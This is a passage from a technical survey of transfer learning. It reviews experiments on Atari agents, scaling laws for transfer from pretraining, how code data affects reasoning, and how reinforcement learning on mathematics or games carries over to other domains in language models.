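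The striking contrast between people and agents is probably somewhat exaggerated. Blüml and colleagues chose these variations partly because most agents did badly on them. The people played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. No group played the original game for a third period, so the study can't separate the benefit of an easier game from the benefit of practice. People also already know what a road is and that stationary cars are harmless. A network that has only played Freeway has had no chance to learn this, so part of the gap comes from knowledge that people transfer from elsewhere.

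Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels handled the changes better. Colour changes did not affect them, and one type, which decides using a tree of simple rules, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops. However, IMPALA stayed above expert human level on average over a wider set of variations, so an agent can still play well after a large relative drop.

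### One game after another

Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, tested transfer between different Atari games in much the way one would want to test a chess network on checkers. They took networks trained on one game, replaced the last layer with random weights, and continued training on another game. They did this for every pairing of ten games, with each of two relatives of DQN, called DQV and DDQN. (Eight of the ten games were the same for both methods.) Each network had a counterpart that learned the target game from scratch. Their measure compares the areas under the two learning curves:

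$$r = \frac{\text{area with pretraining} - \text{area from scratch}}{\text{area from scratch}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that the pretrained network scored 50% more over the whole of training, because it started better, learned faster or finished better. The results for the 180 pairings are below, with ratios within 0.1 of zero counted as no effect.

| Method | Pretraining helped | No effect | Pretraining harmed |
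|---|---|---|---|
| DQV | 23 | 18 | 49 |
| DDQN | 7 | 53 | 30 |

The pattern is hard to explain by how similar the games are. Sabatelli and Geurts included Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist because both involve steering through a maze, yet with DQV, pretraining on Ms. Pac-Man gave a ratio of −0.985 on Bank Heist, close to a total loss. Pretraining on Boxing helped with Fishing Derby (0.552), but pretraining on Fishing Derby harmed performance on Boxing (−0.893). All nine other games helped DQV with Fishing Derby, and none helped it with Pong.

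Transfer here seems to depend more on the target game than on the pair of games. If it came from shared knowledge about mazes or moving balls, the pair should matter. Almost any head start in processing images may help in Fishing Derby, while the old weights mostly hinder learning in Pong, but these results can't show whether that is the reason. They do undermine the assumption that a network learns general video-game skills from a single game. Even the favourable cases depended on the learning method, since seven of the source games that helped DQV with Fishing Derby had almost no effect on DDQN's performance in that game or made it worse.

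Training on a second game also affects the first. Kumaran, Hassabis and others at DeepMind worked on this problem of catastrophic forgetting with Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, slows down learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. After the network has learned task A, training on task B minimises

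$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $L_B$ is the ordinary error on task B, $\theta_i$ is a weight and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of task A. $F_i$ estimates how much performance on A depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the old task counts. With $\lambda = 2$, moving a weight by 0.5 costs 2.5 if its $F$ is 10 but only 0.025 if its $F$ is 0.1. The network therefore learns B mainly with the weights that A can spare.

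Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence. With ordinary training, an agent never retained more than one game, because learning each new game erased the last. With a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to earlier games, an agent could retain several, though it didn't perform as well as ten separate networks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the basic effect on altered images of handwritten digits. The penalty greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

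This drawback arises because protecting old weights leaves fewer free for learning new games. It also shows why remembering isn't the same as transfer. An agent may be able to play ten games because none has erased the others, yet have learned the tenth more slowly than a fresh network would.

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, tried to reuse earlier learning without forgetting it. For each new task they froze the existing network and added a new one beside it, with connections that let the new network use the old one's features. The old weights never change, so the system cannot forget earlier tasks. In tests on Atari games and 3D mazes, this design did better than pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and Rusu and colleagues found transfer both in the early layers, which process the image, and in the later ones, which control play. Features learned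 in one game can therefore help in another, provided that the learner can use the helpful ones and ignore the rest. However, the system grows with every task, and adapting to a change can still take a lot of training. *Schema Networks* reports that a progressive network trained on Breakout needed a good deal of further training after a wall was added in the middle of the screen.

### More levels, more games, more tasks

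All these programs used general learning methods, but the trained networks were not general, probably in part because each was trained on only one game. In Pong, as long as the opponent follows the ball, tracking the opponent earns as many points as tracking the ball, so training does not favour tracking the ball, which is the approach that would transfer. More varied training should make such shortcuts less reliable.

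*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested transfer between levels of a single game. The researchers built CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. They trained nine agents for 256 million steps each, on different numbers of levels, and tested them on unseen levels. Because the same generator produced the training and test levels, any gap between the two scores had to come from the agent learning features specific to its training levels. The gap was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels saw about two million.

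For comparison, a person who has finished a few levels of a platform game can usually play the next one. OpenAI extended the test in 2020 with Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels. Both results concern what Chollet calls local generalisation, since a new CoinRun level is a new case of a known task. An agent trained on varied levels may still learn the wrong goal. If the coin always lies at the end of the level, the agent may learn to run to the end and ignore the coin.

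Google's Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022) extended training from many levels to many games. A single network learned 41 Atari games from recordings of other agents' play and reached roughly human level overall. When researchers fine-tuned it on small amounts of data from five held-out games, the pretraining generally helped. This result is much better than Sabatelli and Geurts's, as Baxter's theory would suggest. But the network was also far larger than DQN and learned by imitating recordings instead of by trial and error, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the number of games.

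Gato, also from 2022, was trained much more broadly, and its results on held-out tasks were mixed. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of its 604-task training set and later fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of them. Pretraining on the full mixture helped with some tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart, but not with the Atari game Boxing, although Gato had trained on many other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggested that Boxing's images look too different from the rest of the data. Gamrian and Goldberg had already shown with their rectangle how much the look of a screen can matter, but it is still surprising that such broad training didn't help with Boxing.

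The clearest case of adaptation among these programs is DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent, 2023). It acts in a simulated 3D world where a generator sets the terrain, the goal and the rules by which objects combine or change when they touch. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by trying things out. It gets several attempts at each task and keeps a memory of what happened across them, and training rewards it for doing well over the attempts. Because the rules differ between tasks, a fixed routine would do badly, so training favors an agent that can find out the rules and then act on them.

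After training on tasks from a pool of billions, AdA could work out new, hand-designed tasks within minutes, about as fast as people, without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning, though AdA was not trained on text. DQN needed 38 days of play for each game, and its weights held only what it had learned about that game, while AdA's also held a procedure for learning new tasks.

DeepMind's researchers found that a larger pool of training tasks improved adaptation, which supports the idea that variety was important. Variety was not sufficient alone, because they found that adaptation also required a large network with a long memory and a curriculum that kept selecting tasks at the edge of what the agent could do. Every task also took place in the same world, with the same body, controls and physics, so in Baxter's terms the new tasks came from the same family as the old ones.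 AdA's success therefore gives no reason to expect that it could learn Breakout, let alone chess. DeepMind's later SIMA 2 and the language models that now play games were first pretrained on text and images, so nobody can attribute their skill at a new game to practice on other games alone.

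## Experiments on pretraining: how much data from one domain is worth in another

A language model is trained on far more varied data than an Atari player, although nobody designs its tasks. It is trained only to predict the next piece of text, but different texts require different skills. Being able to add helps it predict what follows "17 + 26 =", and being able to translate helps it continue a half-finished French version of an English paragraph. The same weights are used for all text, so a feature that is useful in many kinds of text, such as keeping track of who "she" refers to, reduces the error in all of them. This resembles the situation in Baxter's theorem, provided that the different kinds of text share parts. The model can also reduce its error by memorising, so good prediction alone doesn't show that it has learned reusable skills.

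Brown and colleagues tested how much GPT-3 could do from a prompt, with no further training.

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

The examples for TriviaQA are other questions with their answers, so the fact the model needs has to come from pretraining. The examples presumably help the model recognise what kind of answer is wanted. Across 42 benchmarks, scores with several examples rose faster with model size than scores without any, though some tasks remained hard even for the largest model. No comparison model was trained without data from the relevant domain, so these scores can't show how much of the performance came from transfer and how much from training on that domain.

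### What English text is worth in Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, made such a comparison for English text and Python code. They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, in three ways:

- on Python alone, starting from random weights
- on English text, then on Python
- on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, then on Python

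They varied the size of the model and the amount of Python, and measured how well each model predicted Python files it hadn't seen. For each pretrained model, they then worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that it follows a simple law:

$$D_T = k\, (D_F)^{\alpha}\, N^{\beta}$$

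$D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of parameters (weights), excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. For transfer from text to Python, $k$ = 19,000, $\alpha$ = 0.18 and $\beta$ = 0.38.

Suppose a developer has 3 million characters of Python, roughly the length of six novels, and a model with 100 million parameters. $(3 \times 10^6)^{0.18}$ is about 14.6, and $(10^8)^{0.38}$ is about 1,096. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 19,000 gives about 305 million, so pretraining on English is worth about 305 million characters of Python, or about a hundred times as much as the developer has.

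The same calculation for other amounts of Python, and for the mix of text and other code ($k$ = 210,000, $\alpha$ = 0.096, $\beta$ = 0.38), gives these values for a model of that size:

| Python available (characters) | Worth of pretraining on text | Worth of pretraining on text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 200 million | 770 million |
| 3 million | 305 million | 960 million |
| 30 million | 460 million | 1,200 million |

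With ten times as much Python, pretraining on text is worth only about 1.5 times as much. Its value relative to the Python available therefore falls as the amount of Python grows, from nearly 700 times to about 15 times. A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much from the same pretraining. Other programming languages helped less than Hernandez and colleagues had expected. They had guessed that using code for half the pretraining data would increase the transfer to a model the size of GPT-3 by more than ten times, and they estimated an increase of about eleven times. They concluded that training on Python itself is much better where possible.

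The law holds only where Python is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues fitted it to cases with at most 10% of the data a model of the given size needs to come within about 1% of its best possible performance. The worked example is probably well inside this range, because even models with 1 million parameters gained from pretraining until they had more than about 100 million characters of Python, and larger models can use more data. The law is also only approximate within its range. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues read off a benefit of about 1,000 times the available data, while the formula gives about 475.

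Before any fine-tuning, the larger models performed as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English text. This could have been transfer, or some Python could have slipped into the text. To check, the researchers deliberately added another 0.3% of Python, which should have doubled the effective data if hidden Python was responsible. The effective data increased 4.5 times, so the text probably contained much less than 0.3% Python, and most of the benefit was probably transfer. The two domains do overlap, however, since Python files contain English in comments and function names.

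Hernandez and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as measuring how close one domain is to another in a given direction, with smaller values meaning closer. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the same kind of law to models of heart signals. Pretraining reduced the data needed on all six tasks, but the paper takes a small exponent, 0.42, on a dataset far from the pretraining data as a sign of limited transfer. The two interpretations conflict because the exponent describes only how transfer grows with the amount of fine-tuning data, and comparing domains also requires $k$.

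The amount of transfer between two domains can also depend on the direction, so *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a separate coefficient for each direction. If the coefficient from one type of scan to another were 0.2, a thousand scans of the first type would count as 200 of the second, but the coefficient in the reverse direction could be quite different.

### When pretraining stops helping

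When there was plenty of Python code to train on, small models did worse if they had first trained on text. They failed to catch up with models trained from scratch even on 10 or 100 times the data they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that the weights settle into a state that suits English and no longer adapt well. It resembles the negative transfer that Gamrian and Goldberg found in Breakout. The researchers used settings tuned for training on English from scratch, so better settings might have solved the problem. They also note that large models might behave differently.

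*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) cites evidence that a stronger penalty on large weights during pretraining can improve results after fine-tuning, even when it makes the model worse at predicting the pretraining data.

Hernandez and colleagues didn't measure how transfer depends on the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did this with Pythia, a publicly available language model with 2.8 billion parameters. He took 15 copies saved at different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on small samples from five datasets, 750 runs in all. He then fitted the loss (the average error in predicting new text from the same dataset) with

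$$L(p, f) = (A\, p^{-\alpha} + G)\, f^{-\beta} + E$$

where $p$ is the number of pretraining steps and $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data. $E$ is the error that no training can remove. The exponents here are not the ones in Hernandez's law. As pretraining continues, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero, but $G$, the transfer gap, stays. Only fine-tuning data can reduce the error that it causes.

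| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap $G$ | Unavoidable error $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Encyclopedia of a fictional world | 2.57 | 0.54 |

With the fitted values, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ for the fictional encyclopedia is about 0.05 by the end of Pythia's 143,000 steps, so unlimited further pretraining would reduce the bracket only from 2.62 to 2.57. This makes sense because text about the real world doesn't contain the biographies of invented people. For the mathematics papers, further pretraining could still remove about a fifth of the bracket.

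The cat genome has a smaller gap than the emails, even though it seems very unlike web text and the emails were in Pythia's pretraining data. Barnett explains that the genome has little structure the model could learn, as the high value of $E$ suggests. A file of random digits would also have a small gap, because the model would have almost nothing to learn from it. So a small $G$ can mean either that pretraining taught the model most of what it needed or that there was little to learn. Barnett used one model size and samples of at most 1,100 tokens (words or parts of words), so the ranking may not hold for other model sizes or larger samples.

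The apparent similarity of two domains does not reliably predict how useful training data will be. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) measured similarity by using a classifier to tell specialised texts from ordinary web text, much as Ben-David and colleagues did with product reviews. Of three specialised collections, on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs, music looked closest to web text, but adding it to pretraining brought the largest gain. This result shows that the measure can mislead, though three collections are too few to establish a rule.

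### Does learning to program improve reasoning?

Developers often include computer code in pretraining partly because they think it improves reasoning in general. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues tested this in *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025, first released in 2024) by training 64 models. In one experiment, they trained models with 470 million parameters on the same total amount of data but varied the share of code. The changes below are relative to a model trained without code.

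| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | about the same as at 25% | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

World knowledge falls because code replaces text that contains facts. Reasoning improves even with a quarter of the text gone, which is evidence of positive transfer. The order of training also mattered. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one trained only on text. Starting from an even mix of code and text instead gave an 8.2% gain and better world knowledge. The models with 2.8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

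In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual explanation. They assembled a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated pure code, with its comments and explanations removed, from material that mixes code with text, such as worked problems in finance or science. They then trained models with the pure code and without it, replacing it with more of the other data. Pure code made the models much better at programming but lowered their mathematics results by 14.38%, with the greatest harm on difficult problems. Zhao and colleagues think the gains in earlier studies came partly from the mixed material, in which people explain their reasoning step by step.

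Some of Aryabumi and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. When they replaced 15% of a code-only training set with notebooks, discussions and questions from programming sites, reasoning improved by 6.3% but programming got worse.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because with a fixed amount of training, an experiment can only show whether code is more useful than the data it replaces. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced general text with code and tested mostly everyday verbal reasoning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, adding code left less room for mathematics and explained code, which are probably better practice for mathematics problems.

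Different kinds of reasoning also respond differently to code in the training data. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models whose training data contained 25%, 35% or 45% code. Models trained on more code scored lower on tests of physical common sense, such as how to use everyday objects, and somewhat higher on questions about social situations. Zhao and colleagues also found that code lowered scores on two of the same physical tests. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimates the effects of pairs of domains and finds that code combined with mathematics or science contributes more than the two do separately, while mathematics and books interfere with each other. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' result, but the difference may depend on how much explanatory text each study counted as code.

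### Closer domains and mixed training

Programming languages are a likely place for similarity between domains to matter. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained some models twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one language, and others once on those tokens plus 64 billion from a second language. Adding C#, which is similar to Java in syntax and use, reduced the error on Java by 20.5% compared with repeating the Java data. Adding Python helped the other six languages, but five of those six slightly harmed performance on Python. Part of the gain may have come from using new data instead of repeating old data, so these figures are better evidence of what a developer short of Java data should do than of how similar Java is to C#.

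The same researchers also trained models on programs paired with translations, where one program in each pair was always in Python. The models became better at translating between other languages, such as Java and Go. This is a more direct sign of a reusable skill, because the paired data contained no translations between those languages.

Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, kept 70% of a small model's training data fixed as ordinary Python and varied the rest, drawing on programming instructions with solutions and on 12 artificial tasks in skills such as search and logical inference. After fine-tuning the models identically, he tested them on 164 programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts worked.

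| Artificial tasks in the varied part | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5% |
| 25% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 20.7% |
| 75% | 18.9% |
| 100% | 15.9% |

Artificial tasks helped when they made up a small share of the training and hurt when they made up a large one. Yet the models easily learned most of these tasks, so progress on one task doesn't reliably show whether it will help with another. Rubin also tried an automatic scheduler that gave more training to whatever the model was expected to improve on fastest. The scheduler almost eliminated the programming instructions, and its models scored 2.4 to 11 percentage points lower than comparable models with fixed mixes. The best share is uncertain because there were so few problems, and the instructions had an advantage because Rubin used the same collection for fine-tuning.

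Mixtures may work partly because a skill needs parts from different sources. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) tests this with questions that require following several relationships between people, such as finding the teacher of someone's sister's neighbour. Some of the training data stated single facts, and some showed chains of reasoning. On questions that used facts missing from the reasoning examples, models trained on both kinds of data did better than models trained on either alone.

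### When a model learns a method instead of a list

The best evidence on how varied training leads to in-context learning comes from a much simpler setting. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic puzzles. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The prompt contains example inputs $x$, which are also lists of eight numbers, and their outputs $y$. Each output is the sum of the numbers in $x$, each multiplied by the matching number in $w$, plus some noise. The model has to predict the output for the next input.

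A model can do this in two ways. It can memorise the tasks from training and work out which of them best fits the examples, or it can use a general method that estimates any $w$ from the examples. One such method, ridge regression, computes

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top} X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

where $X$ contains the example inputs, $y$ their outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise and $I$ is the identity matrix.

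Suppose each task has one hidden number, $w$, and the model saw only $w$ = 1, 2 and 5 in training. The user's hidden number is 3, and the examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, so the correct output for an input of 3 is 9. A model that memorises will choose $w$ = 2, the closest fit among its training tasks, and predict 6. Ridge regression with $\sigma^2$ = 0.25 estimates $w$ as 15 / 5.25, or about 2.86, and predicts 8.6.

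Raventós and colleagues found that models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they had memorised them, and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, the models' behaviour moved towards ridge regression. The effect of extra data changed more sharply, at a threshold somewhere between 16,000 and 33,000 tasks. Below it, more examples of the same tasks made the models worse at new tasks, because they memorised the old ones more exactly. Above it, more examples made the models better at new tasks, and they did nearly as well as the best possible method, although memorising would have given a lower training error.

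Chollet's claim that a prompt only retrieves a stored routine fits these models when they are trained on few tasks, because the prompt then selects a memorised answer. When they are trained on many, the prompt supplies the data for a general procedure, though that procedure is still limited to one family of tasks, as AdA's was. Raventós and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text, so their threshold can't be converted into an amount of web data.

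### From small models to the largest ones

Hernandez and colleagues extended their law to a model the size of GPT-3, though they call the result speculative. They estimated that pretraining on text alone would be worth about 370 million characters of Python before any deliberate training on Python, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8. That would fit GPT-3's gains from a few examples. But the estimate assumes that examples in a prompt work like fine-tuning data, and it extrapolates the law by a factor of 100 in model size and 100,000 in the amount of Python.

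Pretraining helps across several kinds of data and a wide range of model sizes, but small experiments are much less reliable for predicting how large the gain will be or which mix of data is best. *The Magic Correlations* warns that conclusions drawn from small models about data mixes may not hold for larger ones. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their smallest models raised the number of tasks the models needed before they stopped memorising, so size doesn't automatically favour general methods.

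Frontier models also train on far more Python than the range Hernandez's law covers, and reinforcement learning after pretraining changes them further. The law is more relevant to domains where data remain scarce, such as a rare programming language or a company's internal records. Even there, it gives only the combined value of all the pretraining data. A developer considering filtering biology out of a large model's training data could not use it to work out how much the model would still learn about biology from chemistry.

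## Experiments on reinforcement learning in language models: train on one domain, test on another

After pretraining, developers turn a language model into a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The scaling laws for transfer don't cover this stage, but it is easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can take a finished model, train it only on a few thousand mathematics problems, and test its programming before and after. If the programming improves, the mathematics training caused the improvement. The model may still have learned nothing new about programming, since pretraining had already taught it to program and the mathematics training may only have made it use that skill more reliably.

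### How a model learns from checked answers

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, use a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. It chooses each word partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program finds the final answer in each solution and compares it with the correct one. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code on a set of tests instead.
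3. The program works out an advantage for each solution, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The advantage of solution $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It can therefore improve only on problems that it already solves now and then. The method also limits the size of each update. Once the probability of a word in a good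 solution has risen by a fifth, say from 10% to 12%, the model gains nothing from raising it further in that round.

The reward depends only on the final answer, and nobody shows the model how to reach it. In supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, the model instead trains to reproduce worked solutions word by word, usually ones written by a stronger model. Neither method clearly applies to requests that have no correct answer, such as one for a wedding speech. For these, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and use its scores as the reward.

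### Mathematics as the training domain

Tan and colleagues trained 63 models on over 50,000 mathematics problems. Most of the models came from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the same family separately on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on the same mathematics problems. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the questions and the type of reward. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote over 100 programs that generate new problems, trained models on one category of problem and tested them on others.

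| Study | Parameters | Trained on | Tested on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 billion | mathematics | programming, science | close to 0 |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 billion | mathematics | logic puzzles | a loss in larger models |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | mathematics | logic puzzles | +15.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | mathematics | programming | −6.9 |
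| Huan and colleagues | 14 billion | mathematics | science, programming, planning, medicine | +20.8 |
| Yin and colleagues | 4 billion | mathematics | programming | +20.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | 4 billion | open-ended chat | mathematics | +7.6 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | 3 billion | algorithmic tasks | algebra | +29.1 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | 3 billion | algorithmic tasks | geometry | +22.3 |
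| Stojanovski and colleagues | 3 billion | algebra | abstract grid puzzles | −2.3 |

According to these figures, training on mathematics can make a model better at programming, worse at it, or neither.

The method of training matters as well as the subject. Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 published reasoning models that do well in mathematics, and found that most had failed to carry their gains to other domains. Those trained by reinforcement learning consistently did better outside mathematics than those trained by imitation. Because these models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues then trained one 14-billion-parameter model both ways. To measure how far the gains carried over, they used a Transferability Index:

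$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation, the index was +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for imitation. Training a model to imitate worked mathematics solutions therefore made it much worse at these tasks.

For other kinds of reasoning, the result depends heavily on a single test. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a planning test from 10.7% to 65.4%. In the index this is a gain of 511%, while a rise from 37.6% to 40.2% on medical questions is a gain of 7%. Imitation scored even higher on planning (68.6%), so its average gain over the four reasoning tests was 15.1 points, not far below the 20.8 points for reinforcement learning. Without the planning test, the average gains are 0.9 points for imitation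 and 9.5 for reinforcement learning. The index can also mislead because it divides by the gain in mathematics. Another imitation model, trained on answers written without long reasoning, improved so little in mathematics that its index for other reasoning was 741.5.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. The model learns from solutions it wrote itself, so training mostly changes how likely it is to write things it might have written anyway. Imitation pushes it towards another model's wording. They counted the affected words and found that reinforcement learning mainly affected connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also affected many words irrelevant to the task. Their measurements of the network's internal activity support this explanation only in part. On tasks that need little reasoning, the internal shift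 was almost the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) as for the better of the two imitation models (38.2), yet the average scores of these two models differed by 32 points.

Yin and colleagues found surprisingly strong transfer from chat to mathematics. They trained a model on 5,000 chat requests, using a reward model that was never given a correct answer, and its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Training on mathematics instead raised the score to 79.8%. The reward model may have learned to reward sound reasoning, which would make it a rough checker of mathematics. On the harder AIME competition problems, the model trained on mathematics scored 14.3%, and the one trained on chat scored 11.7%.

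Training on mathematics was much less useful for chat. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's responses with a reference model's, the starting model won 4.3% of comparisons. Training on mathematics raised this to 29.9%, and training on chat to 61.2%. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, all with checkable answers, won only 30.3%. Adding subjects did not make up for the lack of a reward for the quality that people want in a conversation. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, all the scores were lower but the order stayed the same.

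### Games and puzzles as the training domain

Transfer from games would be more impressive, since Snake has little in common with a mathematics exam. Three studies have looked for it.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) used four kinds of logic puzzle. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used Snake and a game in which the model judges whether a pictured object has been rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) converted many games, including arcade games and mazes, into grids of text symbols and trained one model on 100 of these games.

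| Study | Parameters | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maniparambil and colleagues | 7 billion | logic puzzles | hard competition mathematics | 16% | 36% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Snake and rotation | seven Atari games, total score | 1,253 | 2,251 |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 text games | generated reasoning problems | 56.0% | 63.5% |
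| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 text games | competition mathematics | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 text games | repairing software | 9.6% | 7.2% |

Maniparambil and colleagues first trained their model to imitate correct puzzle solutions from DeepSeek Reasoner, a much stronger model. The starting model could hardly solve the puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no successes to reward. After imitation alone, the share of hard mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 23%. Reinforcement learning on puzzles then raised it to 29%, or to 36% when a variant with a bonus for unusual correct solutions was used instead. None of the training after pretraining and instruction training included mathematics problems.

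To find out what had carried over, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label each stretch of the model's reasoning as, for example, computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. Before training, the model's attempts at the mathematics problems averaged only 2.8 stretches. After it had imitated puzzle solutions, they averaged 19.6 and included checks and hypotheses, which had been almost absent before. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the chains of computing and checking longer but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus restored much of both. The model therefore seems to have carried over a way of working, which it applied to mathematics it already knew. However, some of that way of working came from DeepSeek Reasoner rather than the puzzles. The test also had only 100 problems, so the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning was only six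 problems.

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the model saw no equations or worked solutions during training, yet it improved on mathematics questions with diagrams. They report a larger average gain on three such tests than a model trained on mathematics had achieved. Snake helped most with questions about coordinates, and the rotation game with questions about angles and lengths. Training on both games worked better than training on either alone, as Baxter's theory would suggest if the games and the questions share parts. However, the instructions for Snake included steps such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, so the model was practising a little geometry, and these hints contributed to the gains. The near-doubling of the Atari total is also less impressive than it looks, because 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. The score in Pong didn't change, and in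 Breakout it fell from 9 to 0.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues made the fairest comparison between training domains. They trained three copies of the same model with the same settings, one on games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They tested each copy on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, the collection by Stojanovski and colleagues. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer, the scores were as follows.

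| Training | Reasoning Gym score |
|---|---|
| none | 56.04% |
| programming | 58.98% |
| mathematics | 62.29% |
| games | 63.48% |

Games had only a small lead over mathematics, and mathematics came first when the length limit was about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. Each domain had only one training run, so another run might reverse the order. The games could also generate endless new situations, while the mathematics and programming problems came from fixed sets, so part of the difference may come from variety rather than subject. The result does show that mathematics has no special status as a training domain for reasoning puzzles, but it is not evidence of a general improvement, since training on games had no clear effect on competition mathematics or software repair.

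### Why the results conflict

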